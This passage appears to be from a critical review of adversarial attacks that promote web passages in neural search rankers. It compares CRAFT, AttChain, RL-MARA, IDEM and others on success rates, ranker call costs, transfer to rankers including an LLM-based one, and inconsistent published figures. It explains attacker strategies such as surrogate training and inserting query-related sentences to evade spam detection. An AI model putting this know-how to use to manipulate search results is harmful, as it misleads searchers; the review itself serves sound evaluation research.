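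Keeping the best version of each passage put 62.2% of the higher group and 29.1% of the bottom group in the top ten. The best position for the inserted sentence was the start of the passage in 63% of the higher group. These passages also reached the top ten most often, which Bigdeli and colleagues take as evidence that early positions work better. But this comparison counts each passage only at its own best position, so passages that did best with a late insertion may have been harder to promote anyway. Comparing all positions within the same passages would avoid this problem.

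For training, they kept only the 3,110 sentences that moved a passage from the higher group into the top ten and the 2,470 that moved one from the bottom into the top 50. These sentences came from 875 of the 1,000 queries. They trained on 800 of those queries, or about 5,100 sentences if the examples were spread evenly.

### Fine-tuning, then preferences

The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce each kept sentence when given the query, the passage and the top-ranked passages. Bigdeli and colleagues fine-tuned two models this way, a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama and a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family.

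The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses failures as well. The fine-tuned model writes several sentences for a passage, and MiniLM ranks the results. The best one in the top ten becomes the preferred sentence s⁺. The best one outside it becomes the rejected sentence s⁻. Training then minimises

−log σ(β × [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)]),

where π is the probability the model gives a sentence, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how sharply to separate the two. Suppose β is 1 and the model finds the rejected sentence seven times as likely as the preferred one. The loss is then −log(1/8) = 2.08. If training reverses the odds, it falls to −log(7/8) = 0.13. (The usual version measures both probabilities relative to the model before this stage, which discourages it from drifting. The printed formula leaves this out.)

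The model learns more from a sentence that narrowly misses the top ten than from one that falls far short, because a near miss is likely to differ in fewer ways from the successful sentence it is paired with. But a passage provides a pair only if some of its sentences reach the top ten and others don't, so the hardest passages probably contribute little.

The second stage matters a great deal. These are the top-10 rates for the Llama version:

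| Test | Fine-tuning only | With preferences |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, ranks 51 to 100 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| MS MARCO, bottom five | 9.2% | 22.2% |
| TREC 2019, ranks 51 to 100 | 66.0% | 79.5% |
| TREC 2019, bottom five | 39.7% | 56.9% |

Without it, CRAFT would have been behind IDEM, EMPRA and AttChain on the first row. The Qwen version's top-10 rate on the first test also fell from 37% to 11% when it was trained on only 40% of the examples. The ablation doesn't include the same language models without fine-tuning, so it can't show what fine-tuning adds to an ordinary prompt.

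### Why the rerun baselines look so weak

Bigdeli and colleagues reran six earlier attacks against MiniLM. Their results for IDEM and EMPRA are far below the published ones, although the target and the starting ranks are the same. The table gives top-10 rates for passages from ranks 51 to 100. The first two columns come from the EMPRA paper and the last two from the CRAFT paper.

| Attack | Surrogate trained on target | Generic ranker | Rerun, MS MARCO | Rerun, TREC 2019 |
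|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 81.3% | 43.4% | 12.9% | 42.1% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 65.3% | 32.1% | 63.9% |
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| AttChain | not tested | not tested | 34.5% | 64.8% |
| CRAFT, Llama version | not tested | not tested | 44.5% | 79.5% |

The MS MARCO test used unusually difficult queries. For 125 of its 200 queries, the data collection had produced no strong result, whereas a random sample of 200 would have included about 25 such queries. This makes the test harder for every attack, including CRAFT, and probably explains much of the gap between the last two columns. AttChain would also do better than its 34.5% on ordinary MS MARCO queries.

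The TREC results are close to those in the generic-ranker column for all five attacks that appear in both. The CRAFT paper doesn't say which surrogate the reruns used, but this similarity suggests one that wasn't trained on MiniLM's rankings. CRAFT was trained on them. In the EMPRA paper, switching from a generic ranker to a surrogate trained on the target's rankings added 21 points for passages ranked 51 to 100 and 30 points for those at the bottom. CRAFT's lead over EMPRA on TREC 2019 is less than one point for passages ranked 51 to 100 and 13 points for those at the bottom, so EMPRA might have done better than CRAFT with equal access to MiniLM. Rerunning IDEM and EMPRA with MiniLM choosing their sentences would show whether this is true.

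The comparison also leaves out the attack that puts the search query in front of the passage. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that filters can easily detect such a prefix, which is a good reason to want a less detectable attack. But without the prefix attack in the comparison, we can't tell how much promotion an attacker gives up by hiding the edit.

CRAFT's edits seem hard to notice by automatic measures, though no human judges read the edited passages. CRAFT adds about 20 tokens, compared with roughly 30 for EMPRA, and a classifier of grammatical acceptability rated the Llama version's passages as highly as the originals.

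### Does CRAFT avoid the calls it objects to?

Bigdeli and colleagues object that AttChain requires continuous access to the target ranker, which rate limits or costs could prevent. They write that CRAFT needs access to the ranker only during training.

Their description of the finished attack contradicts this. In both the text and the pseudocode, the ranker supplies the top passages as context, then reranks every candidate sentence at every position, and the attack keeps the best version. With five sentences at each of five positions, that would be 25 model calls, as many as AttChain makes. They don't test a single sentence in a fixed position without reranking, so we don't know how well the trained model works by itself.

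Training also takes many calls. If the model proposed five sentences for each of the 10,000 passages and each sentence were tried in five positions, the first round alone would require 250,000 calls, enough for AttChain to attack 10,000 documents. Moving the search into training is worthwhile only if the attacker has many documents to promote or can make the calls to another ranker.

The second option is realistic because anyone can download MiniLM. An attacker could train CRAFT against it, use it to choose the sentences, and submit the finished documents to a closed target. MiniLM would then serve as a surrogate, even though nobody trained it to imitate the target. Whether this works depends on how well the edits transfer to other rankers.

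The paper tests four. ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa are cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO, like MiniLM. Qwen3-Embedding compares vectors. RankZephyr is a language model with 7 billion parameters that reads 20 passages at a time and puts them in order. (The tables call it RankLLM, after the software that runs it, but it isn't the DeBERTa ranker of that name in the RL-MARA and AttChain experiments.) These are the top-10 rates on TREC 2019 for passages that MiniLM ranked 51 to 100:

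| Ranker | CRAFT, Llama version | EMPRA | AttChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 79.5% | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| ELECTRA | 76.2% | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 72.3% | 68.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 53.7% | 49.9% | 41.1% |
| RankZephyr | 41.1% | 32.1% | 30.9% |

CRAFT's edits transfer almost fully to the similar rankers but lose about half their effect on RankZephyr. CRAFT's lead over EMPRA is largest on RankZephyr, at nine points, which is the best evidence that the model learns something in training that isn't specific to MiniLM.

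But AttChain's edits transfer too. The tables appear to reuse documents made for MiniLM, and if so, AttChain reached 59.0% on ELECTRA without calling it. AttChain's 25 calls can also go to a downloaded ranker, as CRAFT's can. The objection to repeated calls therefore applies much less to the method than to how Liu and colleagues ran it.

The edits also work on queries that were not in the training set, including the TREC queries and the MS MARCO test queries. But the tests all use the same English web passages, and Bigdeli and colleagues leave other languages and specialised collections for future work.

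### An inserted sentence is a different kind of edit

IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT add text without replacing any of the original words and, like the one-word attack, can introduce a subject that the passage never mentions. In one failed attack, CRAFT added a sentence about the length of a day on Venus to a passage about waiting times for disability hearings. An attack limited to a list of synonyms could not have made that edit.

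The usual measures are hard to compare between attacks that insert sentences and those that swap in synonyms. An insertion gets a perfect score for preserving the original text, even if the new sentence is the first thing a reader sees. Under an edit budget counted in words, 12 scattered synonyms and a new 12-word sentence count the same, although the sentence can match the search query far more directly.

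As with AttChain's borrowed phrases, some of the rise in rank may be deserved, because the added text can make a document more relevant to the query. CRAFT's ban on direct answers is meant to prevent this, but IDEM has no such rule, and FSAP's documents address the question throughout. None of the four papers tests for this by comparing the attack's effect on rank with that of an ordinary, honest sentence about the query's subject, of the same length and in the same position.

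## Attacker knowledge, calls to the ranker and results compared

An attacker choosing between these methods needs to know how much the target ranker reveals and how many calls it allows. The call counts in this table include only calls made while editing one document, not those used to train a surrogate or the one that returns the original ranked list.

| Attack | Access to the target | Surrogate | Calls per document | Edit | Source of candidates | Which edits stay |
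|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raval and Verma's search, which lowers documents | Scores | No | Up to about 50,000 | One to five changed words | Combinations of earlier candidates | Those that lower the score most |
| PRADA | Ranks | Yes | Up to 50, or 20 for passages | Synonyms | Shifted word vectors and a synonym list | Each swap that improves the rank |
| PAT | Ranks, for training | Yes | 0 | Short text at the start | Gradients and a language model | Best total score on the surrogate |
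| IDEM | Ranks for training, or none | Yes | 0 | One inserted sentence | BART | Best mix of coherence and surrogate score |
| RL-MARA | Ranks, for training | Yes | 0 | Words, phrases and sentences | PRADA, PLAT and PAT | All that the trained networks pick |
| EMPRA | Ranks for training, or none | Yes | 0 | One inserted text | Shifted sentence vectors | Best candidate on the surrogate |
| AttChain | Ranks | No | Up to 25 | Rewritten text | A language model and anchor documents | Best of five rewrites per round |
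| FSAP | None | No | 0 | A whole new document | A language model with examples | No selection by rank |
| CRAFT | Ranks | No | 25, with five sentences and five positions | One inserted sentence | A fine-tuned language model | Best-ranked version |
| Query center, best of 20 positions | Parameters and scores | No | 20 | One inserted word | Word nearest the query's average vector | Highest-scoring version |

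The attacks with zero calls choose their edits without querying the target ranker. The attacker would still need one call to find out whether the finished document ranks higher.

### How much of the list the attacker sees

The papers on PRADA, IDEM, RL-MARA and AttChain all describe their setting as decision-based, but the attacks depend on the ranks to different degrees. Wu and colleagues point out that search engines usually return only the top of the list, but in the experiments the attacker can see the rank of a document near the bottom of a list of 100.

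If a search engine showed only ten results, AttChain couldn't detect that a rewrite had raised a document from rank 98 to 15. It also couldn't calculate how many words to change, because its formula uses the document's current rank. PRADA would reject every swap until a single one lifted the document into the top ten, which would probably never happen for a document at rank 98.

PAT, IDEM and RL-MARA would be less affected, because they don't need the target document's rank while editing. Their surrogates would still have less training data. Liu and colleagues trained PAT's surrogate on 29 passages from each list, and a list of ten would give far fewer pairs to compare.

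### One document, four attacks

Liu and colleagues print one document that four attacks on RankLLM edited. The document, a page about what the location of a headache means, starts at rank 98 for a search query about medication for tension headaches.

| Attack | Visible change | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Seven swaps, such as "location" to "site" and "problems" to "issues" | 18 |
| PAT | Eleven words at the start, including "where do pains in head live" | 26 |
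| IDEM | A sentence saying that "tension factors, including headaches with medications" can trigger the condition | 7 |
| AttChain | Phrases including "strain or pressure", "requires specific treatments" and "drug-based strategies" | 2 |

IDEM's sentence repeats "tension" and "headaches" and uses "medications". It is grammatical but makes little sense, since it lists headaches among the causes of headaches. AttChain's phrases replace the query's words with related ones, using "strain" for "tension", "treatments" for "treating" and "drug-based" for "medication". This wording should be harder to catch with a detector of repeated query words. Neither edit adds information about which medicine to take, so the page is hardly more useful than before, even though it moved from rank 98 to rank 2.

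PRADA's result is the strangest because the page climbed 80 places even though none of the seven visible swaps adds a word about tension, treatment or medicine. Liu and colleagues show only a few key sentences from the page, so swaps elsewhere may have helped.

One example can't show which attack is better. PRADA beat PAT by eight places in this one, but across all the lowest-ranked documents in the same experiment, PAT put 14.9% into RankLLM's top ten and PRADA only 6.7%. AttChain also did much better here than it usually does, since only 31.6% of its documents from this group reached the top ten.

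The printed texts may not be exactly what the ranker scored. The original page has "sensitive of pain" and the IDEM version has "sensitive to pain", but IDEM never changes existing words.

### What the published call counts include

For attacks on RankLLM, Liu and colleagues report these average numbers of calls per document:

| Attack | Calls |
|---|---|
| PRADA | 218.4 |
| PAT | 74.8 |
| IDEM | 72.4 |
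| AttChain | 25.0 |

According to the paper, AttChain's number is low because it doesn't have to call the target repeatedly to train a surrogate. The other three numbers therefore seem to include training calls, but the paper gives no formula for dividing these among the documents.

The numbers must include more than the calls made during the attack, because PAT and IDEM need at most one call, to check the finished document. PRADA makes one call per word, so it would make at most 25 with the edit budget in these experiments.

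Adding the calls used to train the surrogate doesn't account for the published numbers either, at least with the usual surrogates. Those numbers come from a mixed set of 5,000 documents, five for each of 1,000 search queries. The largest surrogate in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* used the target's lists for 6,837 search queries. That adds about 1.4 calls per document, far below the published 72.4.

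A much larger training set would come closer to the figures for PAT and IDEM. Wu and colleagues report 0.37 million training queries for MS MARCO documents. One call per query, divided among 5,000 documents, is 74 calls per document, which falls between the two figures. This may be a coincidence. If both attacks used the same surrogate, they should have the same count, apart from any final check.

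PRADA's higher call count may come from trying more synonyms. Liu and colleagues' RL-MARA paper describes PRADA as choosing, from a pool of candidates, the synonym that most improves the ranking, but Wu and colleagues' algorithm tests only one synonym per word. If 74 of the 218 calls were for training, the remaining 144 would allow about six tests for each of 25 words.

These are guesses based on four averages. AttChain may not need fewer calls than the other attacks in general, because the comparison depends on how many documents share a surrogate.

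### Sharing the cost of a surrogate

The average cost of an attack is

calls per document = (training calls ÷ documents attacked) + calls during the attack.

For an attacker with 10 documents, IDEM's largest surrogate costs 6,837 ÷ 10 = 683.7 calls per document. With 1,000 documents, it costs 6.8. The same calculation for the other attacks gives:

| Attack | Training calls | Calls during the attack | Cost for 10 documents | Cost for 1,000 documents |
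|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, passages | 6,837 | 20 | 703.7 | 26.8 |
| PAT | 6,980 | 0 | 698.0 | 7.0 |
| IDEM, large surrogate | 6,837 | 0 | 683.7 | 6.8 |
| IDEM, small surrogate | 200 | 0 | 20.0 | 0.2 |
| IDEM, surrogate trained on other data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttChain | 0 | 25 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The last column counts calls per document, so the whole job takes 1,000 times as many. The table uses the maximum number of rank checks for PRADA and leaves out the calls that return the original lists.

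AttChain makes far fewer calls to the ranker than PAT or IDEM with the large surrogate when attacking 10 documents, but more when attacking 1,000. AttChain and IDEM make the same number of calls at about 273 documents (6,837 ÷ 25) with the large surrogate, and at eight with the small one. PRADA also makes calls during the attack, so it needs fewer than AttChain only above 1,367 passages, and never does with 50 rank checks per document.

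Like PAT and IDEM, RL-MARA calls the ranker during training, so the average number of calls per document falls as more documents are attacked. Liu and colleagues don't report how many calls it makes, but if it made several thousand, the average would be in the hundreds for 10 documents and below ten for 1,000.

An attacker can't always spread the training calls over this many documents. Someone promoting one product page gains nothing from being able to reuse the surrogate on 999 others. A surrogate may also become a poor copy when the operator updates the ranker, and the attacker then has to make more training calls.

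The two kinds of call also differ in a practical way that a count doesn't show. To train a surrogate, the attacker runs ordinary searches and records the results. To test an edit on a public search engine, the attacker must first publish the edited page and wait for the engine to index it. AttChain's 25 calls, all for the same search query, would mean publishing 25 versions of the page, five per round. Liu and colleagues argue that making few calls helps AttChain avoid suspicion, but the engine's operator might find 25 versions of one page more suspicious than several thousand unrelated searches.

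Making few calls per document is of little use if most attacks fail. On RankLLM's lowest-ranked documents, AttChain makes 25 calls per document and moves 31.6% of the documents into the top ten, which works out to about 79 calls (25 ÷ 0.316) for each one that gets there. On BERT, where the success rate is 39.1%, the figure is about 64 calls.

### What the training calls buy

Each training call can supply a lot of data. Liu and colleagues took 29 passages from each list, enough to form about 400 pairs in which the target ranked one passage above the other. The lists for 6,980 search queries gave them about 2.7 million pairs.

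On the TREC 2019 search queries, the resulting surrogate shared 77.0% of its top ten with MiniLM, the target. The reported overlap between two BERT rankers trained the same way but with different random seeds is 75.3%. By this measure, about 7,000 calls were enough to copy MiniLM as closely as those two rankers match each other. But the measure covers only the top ten, and the documents being attacked usually start much further down.

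PAT was much more effective when it used a surrogate trained to copy MiniLM. With a surrogate trained on MiniLM's lists, it moved 10.2% of passages from the bottom of MiniLM's list of 1,000 into the top 50, compared with 2.4% when it used a ranker trained only on MS MARCO's own labels.

Even the better surrogate overestimated the attack's success. When Liu and colleagues ranked the edited passages with the surrogate, 25.8% reached the top 100, compared with 15.2% when MiniLM ranked them. An attacker who makes no calls to the target while editing can't tell which passages succeed only on the surrogate. The attacker could use PAT to create several triggers for each passage on the surrogate, then choose between them with a few calls to the target.

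A small number of training calls may be wasted. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* reports a rerun of PRADA in which the surrogate trained on 200 of the target's lists did slightly worse than the one trained on other data, which required no calls. The 200-call option in the table therefore saves calls only for attacks that work with a surrogate trained on so few lists.

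### RL-MARA against AttChain

Liu and colleagues left RL-MARA out of the AttChain experiments, but the RL-MARA and AttChain papers describe the same test on MS MARCO with the same edit budget. The target rankers have nearly the same MRR@10 in both papers. For all three rankers, the reported results for PRADA, PAT, IDEM and overwriting with query words are identical.

These are the top-10 rates:

| Ranker and starting ranks | RL-MARA | AttChain, GPT-3.5 | AttChain, Llama |
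|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, bottom five | 36.9% | 39.1% | 34.0% |
| PROP, bottom five | 36.0% | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| RankLLM, bottom five | 34.3% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| BERT, ranks 30 to 60 | 90.2% | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| PROP, ranks 30 to 60 | 88.7% | 92.8% | 89.6% |
| RankLLM, ranks 30 to 60 | 85.8% | 87.5% | 82.9% |

AttChain with GPT-3.5 does better than RL-MARA in five of the six rows. The exception is RankLLM's lowest-ranked documents, where RL-MARA does better. With Llama, AttChain is ahead in only two rows. The choice of language model therefore matters about as much as the choice of attack.

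The differences for the lowest-ranked documents are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. With 5,000 documents per attack, the standard error of a difference between two such rates (the typical size of a chance difference) is about one percentage point if documents succeed or fail independently, and about two points if all five documents for a query succeed or fail together. AttChain's 2.2-point lead on BERT and its 2.7-point deficit on RankLLM are between one and three standard errors. Its leads of more than four points on BERT and PROP for documents from ranks 30 to 60 are harder to explain by chance.

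AttChain also has two possible advantages unrelated to the quality of its search. Its formula can assign more than 25 words in total, whereas RL-MARA stops when the next edit would exceed the limit. AttChain also checks every rewrite on the real target, while RL-MARA relies on the surrogate throughout. However, RL-MARA was trained on the test documents, and AttChain involved no training.

When the target ranker changes from BERT to RankLLM, AttChain with GPT-3.5 and PAT each lose 19% of their top-10 rate for the lowest-ranked documents. IDEM loses 16%, and RL-MARA only 7%. Perhaps RL-MARA's networks adapt to each target during training, while AttChain uses the same prompts for every ranker. Having a surrogate doesn't alone explain RL-MARA's smaller loss, since PAT has one too.

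Neither attack is clearly better at hiding its edits from the spam detector. At the most lenient setting, the detector flagged 6.2% of RL-MARA's documents and 6.3% of AttChain's. At the strictest, it flagged 40.3% and 38.2%. These gaps mean little, because results also vary between the papers for the same baseline, which stuffs documents with query words. At one middle setting, the detector flagged 76.3% of the baseline's documents in the RL-MARA paper and 64.0% in the AttChain paper.

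AttChain's text is more predictable to GPT-2 than RL-MARA's. Its average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) was 38.3, compared with 43.8 for the original documents. RL-MARA's was 53.5, compared with 44.2 for its originals. Some of the gap between the two attacks may come from the choice of documents, since IDEM's perplexity was also higher in the RL-MARA paper (55.6) than in the AttChain paper (48.5).

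### The same figures for two different collections

Identical baseline results on MS MARCO make sense if Liu and colleagues reused them. The match outside MS MARCO is a problem because the RL-MARA paper's second set of experiments uses 242 search queries on ClueWeb09, a collection of 50 million web pages, while the AttChain paper uses 100 search queries from TREC 2019.

For the BERT ranker, the four baselines have the same 24 figures on ClueWeb09 and TREC 2019. For example, when the attack overwrote text with query words, Liu and colleagues report a mean gain of 65.9 positions and a top-10 rate of 21.8% for the lowest-ranked ClueWeb09 documents. The AttChain paper gives the same two figures for TREC 2019. A few success rates of 100% could match by chance, but the other figures can't plausibly do so. For PROP and RankLLM, the figures differ between the collections, as expected.

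At least one of the papers therefore almost certainly contains the wrong rows for BERT. The conference version of AttChain by Liu and colleagues still has those rows. Until someone finds the original results, no reliable comparison supports AttChain's lead over the baselines on BERT and TREC 2019.

### Mean rank gains that do not fit

AttChain's documents from ranks 30 to 60 should start at rank 45 on average, so its mean gain of 44.5 positions on BERT would put the average document above first place. RL-MARA's documents in this group should start at the same average rank, and its gains have a similar but less obvious problem.

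The gain of 42.2 on BERT looks possible, since it implies an average final rank of 2.8. But Liu and colleagues also report that only 30.2% of these documents reached the top five and 90.2% reached the top ten. The lowest average rank that fits these rates puts 30.2% of the documents in first place, the next 60.0% at rank 6 and the remaining 9.8% at rank 11:

0.302 × 1 + 0.600 × 6 + 0.098 × 11 = 4.98.

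The mean gain therefore can't exceed 45 − 4.98, or about 40.0. The same method gives these limits for all three rankers:

| Attack and ranker | Reported mean gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| RL-MARA, BERT | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| RL-MARA, PROP | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| RL-MARA, RankLLM | 39.7 | 39.6 |
| AttChain, BERT | 44.5 | 43.5 |
| AttChain, PROP | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| AttChain, RankLLM | 40.5 | 42.8 |

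The limits for AttChain are looser because its paper doesn't report how many documents reached the top five. Its result on PROP is possible only if the documents that reached the top ten had an average rank of 1.3 or better.

Chance doesn't explain the excess. The average starting rank of 5,000 documents chosen at random from this range would nearly always lie between 44.7 and 45.3. For the BERT figures to be possible, that average would have to be at least 46.0 for AttChain and 47.2 for RL-MARA. Leaving out failed attacks doesn't explain the excess either, because both attacks have a 100% success rate in this group on BERT.

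The documents might have started lower than the papers say, for instance if the selection favoured the bottom of the range. IDEM's reported gain on BERT would fit this explanation, since it is at its limit of 39.6. But AttChain's gain on BERT is also too large for the lowest-ranked group, where the average starting rank is fixed at 98.

RL-MARA's reported gains for the lowest-ranked documents are barely possible. They are 88.1 on BERT, 87.0 on PROP and 85.0 on RankLLM, while the highest possible gains, allowing for the documents that failed to rise, are about 88.4, 87.1 and 85.3. To get this close on all three rankers, almost every document that rose would have to finish at exactly rank 1, 6 or 11. IDEM's gain for this group on BERT is 69.6, well below its limit of about 80.

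Neither paper explains these figures, which do not fit the sampling both papers describe. Some of the claims depend on them. For example, Liu and colleagues write that RL-MARA improves on IDEM's mean gain by 34.5% on RankLLM, which comes from dividing 85.0 by 63.2. The top-10 rates don't have this inconsistency, so they are a better basis for comparing the attacks, although they come from the same tables.

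AttChain's code is public, so other researchers could rerun it and record each document's starting and final rank. For RL-MARA, they would need the original code or records from Liu and colleagues.
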